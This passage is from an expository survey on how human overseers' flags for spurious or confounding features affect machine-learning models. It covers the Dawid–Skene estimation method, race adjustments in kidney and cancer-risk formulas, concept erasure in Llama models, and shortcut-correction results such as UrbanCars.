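These figures also assume that the overseers judge independently. Suppose three radiologists all learned from the same textbook that a certain shadow is a scanner artefact. Their three flags amount to a single judgement, so the probability that the shadow is a confounder is 63%, the same as with one flag. Sharing only some judgements also greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. The table shows the probability that a feature is a confounder when every overseer has flagged it, assuming that the whole panel shares a single judgement on some randomly chosen features.

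| Features on which the panel shares one judgement | Three flags out of three | Ten flags out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 89% | 79% |
| 50% | 73% | 66% |
| All | 63% | 63% |

If overseers sometimes share a judgement instead of judging independently, ten unanimous flags are weaker evidence of a confounder than three. Ten independent overseers would all flag a real confounder only 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, they likely shared a judgement.

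Agreement statistics cannot show whether this has happened. Two independent overseers with the error rates above would have a κ of only 0.32, close to the clinical figures, but three flags from such overseers would together be good evidence. Overseers who always share one judgement would have a κ of 1, and their flags would be right 63% of the time. A panel with low agreement can therefore be more reliable than one with high agreement. A system could at least use the probability that a flag is right to choose a penalty strength, instead of banning every flagged feature.

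### Errors that experts have in common

Real experts seem to make errors that depend on what they are labelling. *Automated interictal epileptic spike detection from simple and noisy annotations* (Mouches, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used magnetic recordings of brain activity from people with epilepsy. Clinicians mark "spikes" in these recordings, abnormal events of about 80 milliseconds that help surgeons find where seizures start. The original annotations, made during routine care, contained 3,323 spikes. Three experts reviewed them, rejected 1,229 (37%) and added about 2,570.

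The original annotators had included some of the rejected spikes, despite doubts, because their apparent locations fitted a brain scan or the patient's symptoms. To test whether the original errors were random, Mouches and colleagues corrupted labels at random and retrained their models. Performance fell sharply once more than 10% of the labels were wrong, and models with 37% random corruption did worse than models trained on the original annotations. The researchers infer that the original errors often resembled true spikes. This evidence is indirect, because nobody examined whether the rejected spikes resembled true ones.

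The 37% is also an imperfect measure of the error rate. The reviewers could see a model's detections, which may have swayed them, and training on the revised labels did not noticeably improve results on new patients. The same neurologist had trained all three reviewers, and one of the three labelled the test patients. If the reviewers shared a misconception, it would be in both the training and test labels, so test scores could not reveal it.

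A second kind of dependence arises when some cases are hard for everyone. In *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification*, Soerensen, Froeslev-Friis and colleagues (2026) asked 228 anaesthetists in Denmark, England and India to grade 20 written cases on a standard scale of patients' health before surgery. The most popular grade got at least 70% of the responses on five cases, between 55% and 69% on eight, and less than 55% on the other seven.

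Four language models, tested in January 2026, matched the anaesthetists' most common grade on 15 to 18 of the 20 cases. The mismatches were mostly on cases where the anaesthetists had disagreed with each other. Each model graded every case nine times, and where it consistently disagreed with the anaesthetists, it usually gave the same answer every time, so nine answers from one model amount to little more than one opinion. We cannot tell from the study whether the models or the anaesthetists were right, because the standard was only the grade most anaesthetists chose.

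If feature judgements follow this pattern, an overseer's average error rate would be a poor guide to their accuracy on the features that matter. Someone who is right 80% of the time overall may be right about nearly every obvious feature and about half of the doubtful ones. If their errors on the doubtful features run equally in both directions, a flag is no better than chance, and adding more flags doesn't help. Seniority doesn't necessarily help either. Soerensen and colleagues cite a German study of 684 surgical patients in which agreement on the same scale did not differ significantly between junior and senior anaesthetists. Similar problems arise in preference data, where people compare language models' answers and disagree with each other.

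### Estimating each overseer's error rates

The odds calculation needs error rates, which a developer seldom knows. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating each annotator's error rates without knowing the right answers. It relies on the pattern of agreement, because someone who often disagrees with most of the others is probably less accurate.

Applied to flags, the method gives overseer j a catch rate a_j, the share of confounders that the overseer flags, and a false-flag rate b_j, the share of relevant features that the overseer flags. It also estimates p, the share of features that are confounders. The calculation runs as follows:

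1. Give each feature a rough probability of being a confounder, such as the share of overseers who flagged it.
2. Use these probabilities to estimate the rates. For a_j, add up the probabilities of the features that overseer j flagged and divide by the total for all features. For b_j, do the same with the probabilities of being relevant. The average probability over all features gives p.
3. Recalculate each feature's probability. Start from odds of p/(1 − p), multiply by a_j/b_j for every overseer who flagged the feature, and multiply by (1 − a_j)/(1 − b_j) for every overseer who did not.
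4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Suppose the method finds that one overseer catches 90% of confounders and falsely flags 10% of relevant features, while each of two others catches 60% and falsely flags 40%. The first overseer flags a feature and the other two do not, so a majority vote would call it relevant. If 30% of features are confounders, the odds that this one is a confounder are 3/7 × 9 × (0.4/0.6)² = 12/7, a probability of 63%.

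The method needs at least three overseers who judge the same features. Each overseer has two error rates, so with three overseers there are seven unknowns, including p. The overseers' flags can form eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. With two overseers, there would be five unknowns but only three independent numbers. Even with three, swapping the meanings of "confounder" and "relevant" would fit the data equally well, so the user has to assume that most overseers do better than chance.

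The basic version also assumes that overseers err independently once the true status of a feature is fixed, and that an overseer's error rates are the same for every feature of a given status. The first assumption fails when overseers share training, and the second fails when some features are harder to judge than others. If three of four overseers share a misconception, the method will count their agreement as accuracy, estimate a high error rate for the fourth, who is right, and give that overseer's judgements less weight.

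A developer can look for misconceptions that overseers share by including features whose status it already knows, such as the grey squares that Ross and colleagues planted in their images, and counting the overseers' errors on those. This works only if the known features include some of the kind that the overseers get wrong.

### Race in kidney formulas

Voting and error rates make sense only if there is a right answer that the overseers are trying to find. In the American dispute over whether clinical formulas may use race, the two sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree.

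Doctors describe kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume the kidneys filter each minute. Laboratories usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly. *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD* (Hsu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that, among 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease, creatinine was 10.7% higher in Black participants than in others of the same age, sex and measured GFR. The standard formulas allowed for such a difference by raising the GFR estimate for Black patients, by about 16% according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), which argues against the practice.

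Opponents of the adjustment point out that higher estimates made patients' kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and eligibility for a transplant. They also object to race as a category. In comments to a federal health agency, the American Society of Nephrology called race a social construct and said that kidney equations should not include it. A single adjustment also ignores the diversity among Black patients.

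Supporters of keeping race in the formula answer that without it, the same estimate means different things for Black and non-Black patients. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* (2023) argues that an estimate of 75 corresponded to much the same measured GFR in both groups under the older formula, but does not under the race-free one. It also complains that the push for immediate adoption left no room for debate. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes the concern that, because of estimates that are too low, Black patients might get too little chemotherapy or miss out on clinical trials. It reviews a simulation using data from 340 Black trial participants, in which removing the race term from the older formula changed the recommendation for up to 18% of patients, depending on the drug.

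Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, measured what each choice does to the estimates. They compared three creatinine formulas on 4,050 people whose GFR had been measured directly. The table gives the median error in millilitres per minute per 1.73 m² of body surface, with a plus sign where the estimate was too high:

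| Formula | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap between the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| Race term deleted from the finished formula | −7.1 | +0.5 | 7.6 |
| Formula fitted again without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.6 |

Some hospitals had simply deleted the term, which put the whole error on Black patients. Refitting the formula without it spread the error over both groups but left the gap between them as wide as before. When the researchers varied the share of Black participants in the data used for fitting, the error moved from one group to the other and the gap stayed the same. Removing a feature can therefore have quite different effects depending on whether the developer edits the finished model or retrains it. Even so, with each of the three formulas, at least 85% of estimates in each group were within 30% of the measured value.

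Race is informative here because creatinine depends on things other than the kidneys. Hsu and colleagues tried to find out which. Adding measures of body composition and creatinine in the urine shrank the race adjustment from 12.8% to 8.7% but did not remove it. Replacing race with genetic ancestry gave almost the same accuracy as race. Replacing creatinine with cystatin C, another substance in the blood that reflects kidney function, made race unnecessary:

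| What the formula used, besides age and sex | Median underestimate in Black participants | Estimates within 10% of measured GFR |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | 3.99 | 31% |
| Creatinine and race | 1.11 | 42% |
| Creatinine and genetic ancestry | 1.33 | 42% |
| Cystatin C | 0.33 | 41% |

Inker and colleagues likewise found that formulas using both creatinine and cystatin C, but not race, were more accurate than those using creatinine alone and had smaller gaps between the groups. The meta-analysis *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) put the average bias of the combined formulas at 1.8 in both groups, although the estimate for Black participants was very uncertain. Where a laboratory can measure cystatin C, most of the conflict over accuracy disappears. An overseer who has to forbid a feature can sometimes avoid losing accuracy by adding a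 better one.

The conflict remains for estimates that use creatinine alone. Race is a relevant feature for patients like those in these American data, so flagging it would be a false flag. But many opponents reject the use of race for reasons that accuracy does not settle, such as harm and the meaning of the category. Bell and Wang found both among the objections behind the word "spurious". If Dawid and Skene's method were applied to a panel of kidney specialists, it would treat this difference in values as a difference in error rates and rate the smaller camp as less competent.

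American institutions have largely sided with removing race from clinical tools. The national transplant network has required race-free formulas since July 2022. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more and more hospitals and fields of medicine are giving up tools that use race, but McGovern (2026), in *From Equation to Equity*, notes that health systems have adopted the new kidney formula unevenly.

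The transplant network also ordered hospitals to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost under the old formula, according to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose researchers led a study of the policy. Nancy Lapid of Reuters reported in March 2026 that Black patients were getting more transplants and waiting less. The American Kidney Fund says the study linked the change to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients, and that more than 21,000 people had their waits shortened. These figures show that the policy widened access, but not that the new estimates are more accurate, since the credited time would move people up the list under any formula. The remedy also uses race itself, because only Black candidates qualify.

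The old rule was hard to undo for individual patients. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026) reports that, of the 274 Black patients eligible for extra waiting time at one hospital, only 109 received it, and 104 lacked the laboratory records needed to claim it.

Outside the transplant system, the choice of formula may matter less. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* (2026) found that, among 21,617 adults in Amsterdam, the old and new formulas almost always gave the same result for whether a person had chronic kidney disease (κ of 0.94 to 0.99).

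### Race in estimates of cancer risk

Including race made Black patients look healthier in the kidney formula, but it can have the opposite effect in cancer screening. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, predicted who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years among 77,836 adults in the American South. A recorded family history of the disease raised the odds by 74% for White participants but made no difference for Black participants.

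The likely reason is poor data. Black participants were more likely to say that they did not know their family history, and less likely to report a known case, even though they had more cancer, so a "no" in their records was weaker evidence of low risk. A model without race gives family history the same weight for everybody, and it underestimated the risk for Black participants. When the researchers let the weight vary by race, the share of Black people among the half of participants at highest predicted risk rose from 66.1% to 74.4%. The AUC for Black participants, which measures how well the model ranks them by risk, barely changed, from 0.608 to 0.611. An overseer who flags race in such a model also affects how well it can use family history, a feature that nobody questioned.

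Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, found more mixed results among 4,230 patients who had had surgery for this cancer. They concluded that including race and ethnicity made the predictions fairer, and it did bring the predicted risks for Black patients closer to the real ones. At the 5% risk threshold for closer follow-up, it also cut the share of recurrences that the model missed among Hispanic patients from 12.0% to 9.2%, but raised it among White patients from 3.1% to 7.9%. The researchers also calculated net benefit, which weighs recurrences caught against unnecessary follow-up, as a percentage of the best possible result. Including race and ethnicity improved it for Asian and Hispanic patients but reduced it for White patients (from 62.7% to 60.4%) and Black patients (from 72.5% to 70.9%). For Hispanic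 patients, following everyone closely would have had a higher net benefit than using any of the models.

How much either side gains depends on how many decisions the feature changes. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, compared risk formulas with and without race for cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The predictions differed considerably, but between 95% and 98% of people would get the same recommendation from both formulas. The rest had risks close to the threshold for treatment or screening, where the benefits and harms nearly balance, so a changed decision made little difference to them. For cardiovascular disease, using race added about 2 units of benefit per 10,000 people to the 388 that the formula without race already provided, where one unit is the value of treating one person who has the disease.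 The gain was small even though Coots and colleagues assumed that the formulas with race were correct, which favours including it.

The gain from using race is larger when treatment is scarce. If only the quarter of people at highest cardiovascular risk could have statins, many of those refused would have a risk well above the level at which treatment is worthwhile. Using race would then add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients to the 533 gained from the formula without it.

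## What each kind of mistake does to a model

Leaving race out of a risk formula reduces its accuracy only if race provides information that the other inputs lack. Likewise, the accuracy a model loses directly from any false flag depends on how much of the flagged feature's information it can recover from its other inputs.

In the toy model from the first section, a hard ban on a relevant feature z raised squared error by 0.25, because z was independent of every other input. If z instead has correlation r with another input, x, which the model may still use, retraining shifts part of z's weight to x, and the increase in error falls to 0.25(1 − r²). The increase is 0.16 when r = 0.6 and about 0.05 when r = 0.9.

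But x can stand in for z only while the two stay correlated, so a false flag can in effect turn a harmless input into a confounder. If their correlation r was 0.9 in training and is zero in use, the added error becomes 0.25(1 + r²), or 0.45, almost twice what it would be if the model lost z and had no substitute. For example, a model that may not use patients' ages could infer them from prescriptions, and would then make more errors when doctors changed what they prescribe.

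### Features that work only in combination

Some features are useless alone but essential in combination with others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, built an artificial example from sequences of ten numbers. The label is 1 if the first two numbers are identical or if the number 2 appears anywhere in the sequence, but not if both are true. Suppose each condition holds in half of the sequences, independently of the other. The label is then 1 half of the time whether or not a 2 appears, so the 2 looks irrelevant when checked on its own. Yet a model that is not allowed to use it can only guess, and its accuracy drops from 100% to 50%.

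Negation also matters when a model judges whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential compounds to a large sum, but it would not without the word "not". By contrast, a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant stays positive if you replace his name with another director's.

Joshi and colleagues express this difference as a probability of necessity. For an example that has the feature and a given label, this is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature were replaced with something else that fits the context. It is high for "not" and zero for "Spielberg". The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would change the correct label to the given one. Neither "not" nor "Spielberg" is sufficient, which is why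 researchers have called both spurious.

To estimate necessity, the researchers masked the feature in 20 examples, had a language model fill the gap with something different, and relabelled the results themselves. They got 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (the share of words the two sentences have in common) and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are far from 0.

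An overseer would have good reason to suspect lexical overlap. On the HANS sentence pairs, which test whether a model relies on shared words, RoBERTa-large was right on 99.9% of the pairs where the second sentence followed from the first, but on only 56.2% of the others. The obvious correction is to make the model ignore overlap.

Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa on data in which overlap did not predict the label, then erased overlap from its internal representation of each sentence pair. The erasure method trains a simple classifier to detect the feature in the representation, deletes the direction the classifier used, and repeats. After about 300 rounds, overlap was largely gone, and accuracy on the task had dropped sharply. Erasing a double exclamation mark planted at the end of the second sentence made no significant difference. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed steady for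 longer and then fell suddenly.

Erasing overlap reduced performance most on pairs that share many words but whose second sentence does not follow from the first. Average performance over all pairs fell less. The flag was supposed to help with these high-overlap pairs. To get them right, a model has to detect that the words are the same and that their arrangement changes the meaning, so it needs the overlap as part of a larger pattern.

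Some of the loss may come from general damage to the representation. If each round deletes one direction, 300 rounds remove almost a third of a 1,024-dimensional representation. The punctuation result suggests that erasure alone need not be so harmful, but punctuation is an imperfect control because it is easier to erase.

An overseer who rightly complains that a model relies too much on "not" can still choose the wrong remedy, such as banning the model from using the word. Part of the link between negation and contradiction in the training data is accidental, because the crowdworkers who wrote the examples often produced a contradiction by negating the first sentence. The rest of the link comes from grammar, and a ban removes both parts. Joshi and colleagues recommend more examples of rare combinations, such as double negation, though they found that balancing the labels was not always enough.

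### Relevant features that nobody meant to flag

A correct flag can damage a relevant feature that overlaps with the confounder inside the network. Many correction methods treat a feature as a direction in the network's internal representation, and two features can have directions that are close together. If both directions have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is ρ, deleting the confounder's direction leaves 1 − ρ² of the relevant feature's squared length (*Hidden not Deleted*, 2026). With ρ = 0.6, 64% remains, and with ρ = 0.9, 19% remains.

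A slanted projection can delete the confounder and leave the relevant feature unchanged, but it must magnify some other inputs by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 for ρ = 0.6 and about 2.3 for ρ = 0.9. If the confounder and the relevant feature lie in the same direction, no linear method can separate them.

Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters measured this side effect in Llama language models in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025). They gave the models sentence openings about people in various professions and compared the odds of "he" and "she" as the next word. Each profession had one score for gender stereotypes (high for plumber, low for nurse) and another for factual gender (high for waiter, low for waitress). They then erased the stereotype from the last layer using three methods. SAL deletes the directions that vary with the stereotype.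 LEACE also removes everything a linear classifier could use to detect the stereotype, but distorts the representation as little as possible. SPLICE, their own method, adds the requirement that the link with factual gender survive.

All three methods reduced the effect of the stereotype. One extra point of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0 before erasure and by 0.8 to 0.9 afterwards, where 1 would mean no effect. The table shows the corresponding multiplier for factual gender, which the models should have kept.

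| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SAL removed most of the factual effect along with the stereotype. SPLICE did better on this measure, but it still changed the effect of factual gender, increasing it in two models and decreasing it in the third. Holstege and colleagues also prove that the choice between these methods makes no difference if the developer later refits a linear last layer without regularisation. In that case, what the method erases determines the loss, and a better projection cannot recover it.

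Developers can also flag a relevant feature by default, by leaving it off a list of features known to be relevant. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) studies penalties that treat listed features lightly and shrink the weights on everything else, so a relevant feature missing from the list is penalized like a confounder. In the paper's simulations, every penalty worked if the confounder was correlated only with listed features. If it was also correlated with unlisted ones, only a penalty that used accurate estimates of each feature's causal effect worked.

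Such a penalty can even favour the confounder. Suppose the answer is u₁ + u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are independent relevant features with unit variance that nobody listed, and that in training a confounder s equals (u₁ + u₂)/√2. A lasso penalty adds up the absolute weights. That sum is 1 + 1 = 2 if the model uses both relevant features but only √2 ≈ 1.41 if it uses s alone, so the model switches to the confounder. A penalty on squared weights would instead split the weight among all three features. Hong and colleagues saw both patterns in their simulations. In a real task with sentence pairs, penalties strong enough to reduce the model's reliance on negation words also made its predictions worse.

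### Why a correct flag can lower accuracy

Removing a confounder can lower a model's accuracy even when it leaves every relevant feature untouched. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows why, using a regression with a single training example.

The answer, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, depends on two relevant features. The confounder is s = z₁ + αz₂ for some fixed number α, so it contains no information beyond those two features. In the training example, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of weights fit this one example perfectly. The model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent tends to find in problems like this.

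Without the confounder, the model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a weight of 0, so its squared weights sum to 4. With the confounder, it can give z₁ and s a weight of 1 each, which lowers the sum to 2. Its prediction is then z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂. The model has in effect given z₂ a weight of α, although z₂ was zero in the only example it saw.

The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with the confounder is wrong by |α − 2| for each unit of z₂, and the model without it is wrong by 2. Removing the confounder therefore raises the error whenever α is between 0 and 4. For one unit of z₂, removal raises the squared error from 0.25 to 4 if α = 1.5, and lowers it from 9 to 4 if α = −1.

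This calculation assumes that s still equals z₁ + αz₂ when the models are in use. If something changes s alone, the model that uses s will be wrong by the full amount of the change, while the model that does not use s will be unaffected. An overseer who expects such changes is right to flag s, but flagging it will still lower accuracy on test data that does not contain them.

Khani and Liang's Proposition 1 extends the result to any number of features and any group of test cases, in linear regression without noise. Training data with fewer examples than features leaves some kinds of variation unseen, as with z₂ above. Removing the confounder raises a group's error if two conditions both hold:

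- The confounder and the answer are related in the same direction (both positively or both negatively) in the unseen variation as in the training data.
- The weight that the model gave the confounder is less than twice the weight that would be best for the unseen variation.

Removing a confounder can help some groups and harm others, because the effect depends on how much each group varies in the unseen features. If the example also has a third feature, z₃, with a true weight of 2, and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, then the model with the confounder gives z₂ the correct effective weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2, which is badly wrong. The model without the confounder gives both a weight of 0. Removal therefore harms groups whose members differ mainly in z₂ and helps groups whose members differ mainly in z₃.

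Khani and Liang also prove that nobody can predict the effect of removing a confounder just from its relationship to the label, unless the two are proportional. Removing the confounder can raise the error even if it is unrelated to the label in both training and test data. The label charts that helped people judge words in reviews would therefore not be enough to predict the effect of removal.

The researchers then tested neural networks on photographs of celebrities. The task was to detect whether a person was wearing lipstick, and the confounder was whether they were wearing earrings. The researchers trained the networks on 1,000 labelled photographs and averaged the results over 50 runs.

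| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy with earrings feature | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, while accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick rose by almost 26. The average fell because two-thirds of the people in the photographs follow the usual pattern of wearing both or neither. If the average weighted the four groups equally, removing the earrings feature would have raised it from 73.3% to 77.6%.

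In Khani and Liang's toxic-comment experiment, the confounders were 17 identity terms such as "gay", "black" and "straight". Replacing them with a neutral token lowered overall accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst terms shrank from 70.1 points to 28.4 for toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 for non-toxic ones. Accuracy changed most for comments containing "gay", rising 19 points on non-toxic comments but falling 40 points on toxic ones.

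The flag may not have been entirely correct in this case. Some comments are toxic towards one group but would not be towards another, so the identity term is sometimes relevant. Some labels were also biased. For example, annotators had marked a comment as toxic for saying that a user was gay. A model that stops copying such labels loses accuracy on a test set that contains them.

For the photographs, the researchers showed that most of the loss of accuracy was avoidable. They used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photographs, then trained a new model on its predicted labels without the feature. The new model reached 83.2%, close to the original 83.5%, which suggests that the images contained enough information and the first model without earrings had seen too few examples. In a similar task with pairs of handwritten digits, removing the confounder reduced accuracy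 less as the labelled training data grew. If a loss of accuracy persists with plenty of data, a false flag is a more likely explanation.

### When one of two confounders goes unmarked

Missing a confounder causes the most trouble when the overseer has found others. Suppose two shortcuts are identical in training, and the model needs a total weight of 1 on them to fit the data. The sum of squared weights is smallest when each has a weight of 0.5. If the overseer bans one, the weight on the other rises to 1, and the model fits the training data exactly as before.

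Now suppose that in use the shortcuts lose their connection with the answer and vary independently, each with a variance of 1. Before the ban, they added 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 to the variance of the error. After the ban, the remaining shortcut adds 1² = 1. The ban doubles the added variance because two independent errors partly cancel out. If the shortcuts had still moved together in use, they would have added 1 before the ban too, and the ban would have changed nothing. The ban helps if only the banned shortcut loses its connection with the answer.

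Khani and Liang worked out a similar case with confounders that are not identical. The answer is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the confounders are s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and only z₁ differs from zero in the single training example. With both confounders available, each gets a weight of 2/3. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1. The effective weights on z₂ and z₃ should both be 2, but the removal moves the weight on z₂ from −2 to −3 and the weight on z₃ from −2 to 0. If z₂ and z₃ vary equally when the model is used, the total squared error falls slightly, from 32 to 29, but predictions get worse for people who differ mainly in z₂.

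Their neural networks showed a small effect of this kind. The researchers gave one model both hair colour and earrings as inputs for predicting lipstick, and another only earrings. Without hair colour, accuracy fell from 37.0% to 33.3% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and from 68.5% to 66.7% when the earrings feature was set to the worst value for each photograph.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger effect. The title refers to the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. Each picture in the paper's UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The model has to classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object beside them, such as a fire hydrant.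 Country cars have country backgrounds and country objects at the same rates.

The researchers then applied correction methods that require labels for which pictures contain which shortcut, and supplied labels for the background, the object or both. Group DRO concentrates training on the group where the model does worst. Subsampling keeps equal numbers of pictures from every group. Last-layer retraining refits only the network's last layer on balanced data. The table shows accuracy on pictures with the usual mix, and how many points it drops when the background, the object or both are the wrong kind for the car. A plus sign marks a gain.

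| Shortcut labels given | Method | Usual mix | Wrong background | Wrong object | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Standard training | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Background | Group DRO | 96.0% | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Background | Subsampling | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Background | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Object | Group DRO | 95.7% | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
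| Object | Subsampling | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Object | Last-layer retraining | 97.4% | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Both | Group DRO | 91.6% | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Both | Subsampling | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Both | Last-layer retraining | 89.7% | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |

Whenever a method had labels for only one shortcut, the accuracy drop for the other one grew, in the worst case to 3.9 times its original size. This harm was easiest to miss with last-layer retraining, because accuracy on the usual mix barely moved. With labels for both shortcuts, all the methods reduced both drops, but accuracy on the usual mix fell more. It fell most with subsampling, which cuts every group to the size of the smallest. Only 0.25% of the pictures have both a wrong background and a wrong object, so about 1% of the data is left.

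Li and colleagues also found a confounder in ImageNet, the most popular benchmark for image recognition. Many of its training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to the test pictures cut a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, and even affected models trained on billions of other pictures. Methods that targeted texture or background seemed to make the network rely more on the watermark. With these methods, adding it raised accuracy on cartons by 36 points, compared with 30 for the standard network. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures of cartons, so the difference is three pictures, and the methods hardly changed the loss from the watermark across all classes.

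### Why fixing one shortcut exposes another

After a correction, a model can do worse when a shortcut is misleading, even if it relies on that shortcut no more than before. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains this by treating each feature as a vote weighted by its strength. Suppose the relevant feature has a strength of 1 and two shortcuts have a strength of 2 each. When only the second shortcut is misleading, the right answer gets 3 votes and the wrong answer gets 2, so the model is right. If a correction removes the first shortcut, the right answer gets only 1 vote against 2, and the model is wrong. The second shortcut is no stronger than it was, but the first no longer happens to offset it.

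This differs from the case of two identical shortcuts, where weight moves from the banned one to the other. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are independent among cars of the same type, which fits Alavi's assumptions. Li and colleagues describe their results as greater reliance on the remaining shortcut, but the loss of accidental support could produce the same accuracy figures.

Alavi proves that in this voting model, removing another shortcut can harm some groups but never lowers accuracy on the worst group. When both shortcuts mislead, removing one changes the vote from 1 against 4 to 1 against 2, so the model is still wrong but by a smaller margin. The model becomes right in every group once the relevant feature outweighs the remaining shortcuts combined, so an overseer need not find every shortcut. The UrbanCars results agree with the first point. Every method given information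 about only one shortcut was more accurate than standard training on pictures with both a wrong background and a wrong object.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Correcting for the background alone lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Correcting for the watermark alone lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Yet each correction raised accuracy on the worst group, from 66.5% to 93.4% for the background and to 85.8% for the watermark. Correcting for both raised it to 98.2%.

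The harm can be much greater when there are many shortcuts. In another experiment, Alavi planted eight shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs and corrected for four of them. Accuracy fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. It dropped significantly for 11 of the 15 combinations of those four and rose for none.

Attempts to remove social biases from language models have produced similar side effects. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four methods to ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted biases about gender, race, religion and profession one at a time. They measured how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype, and how often it preferred a sensible continuation to an irrelevant one. Reducing the targeted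 bias often increased others or made the model less coherent. The results for religion are the least certain because the test had only 78 examples on it, giving a standard error of about 6 points.

### When both mistakes occur together

A false flag does more harm if the model can still use a confounder instead. Alavi's corrections edit training pictures, for instance by giving a bird a random new background and keeping its label, so that the background stops predicting the label. Sometimes an edit also changes the bird, so the training data includes a land bird labeled "water bird". This teaches the model to ignore the bird, as a false flag on the relevant feature would.

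Suppose the bird indicates the right class in 95% of the original data, and an unmarked confounder does so in 90%. If a share δ of the edits change the bird to the other class, the bird's apparent reliability falls to 0.95(1 − δ) + 0.05δ, which reaches 90% at δ = 5.6%. With any more bad edits, the model relies on the confounder instead of the bird and misclassifies every picture where the confounder indicates the wrong class. If the overseer has found all the confounders, the bird only has to be more reliable than chance, so the model can tolerate bad edits up to δ = 50%. These figures assume that the two classes are equally common; the model tolerates fewer bad edits if they are not.

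The same interaction appeared in the photographs. When the correction covered the background but not the watermark, making 5% of the edits bad lowered accuracy on the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. When it covered both shortcuts, accuracy was still 85.9% with twice as many bad edits. Alavi raised accuracy further, to 96.9%, by dropping a training term that forced the model to give the same answer before and after each edit, including the bad ones.

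### How each mistake shows itself

A false flag removes a feature that helps the model on ordinary data, so performance usually drops when the model is tested on such data. A missed confounder also helps on ordinary data, so it improves the results of the same test. Its harm appears only when conditions change, as it did when Zech and colleagues tested the pneumonia network on X-rays from Indiana.

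| | Accuracy on ordinary data | Accuracy where the confounder misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flag | Often lower | Usually higher |
| False flag | Usually lower | No gain, and often a loss |
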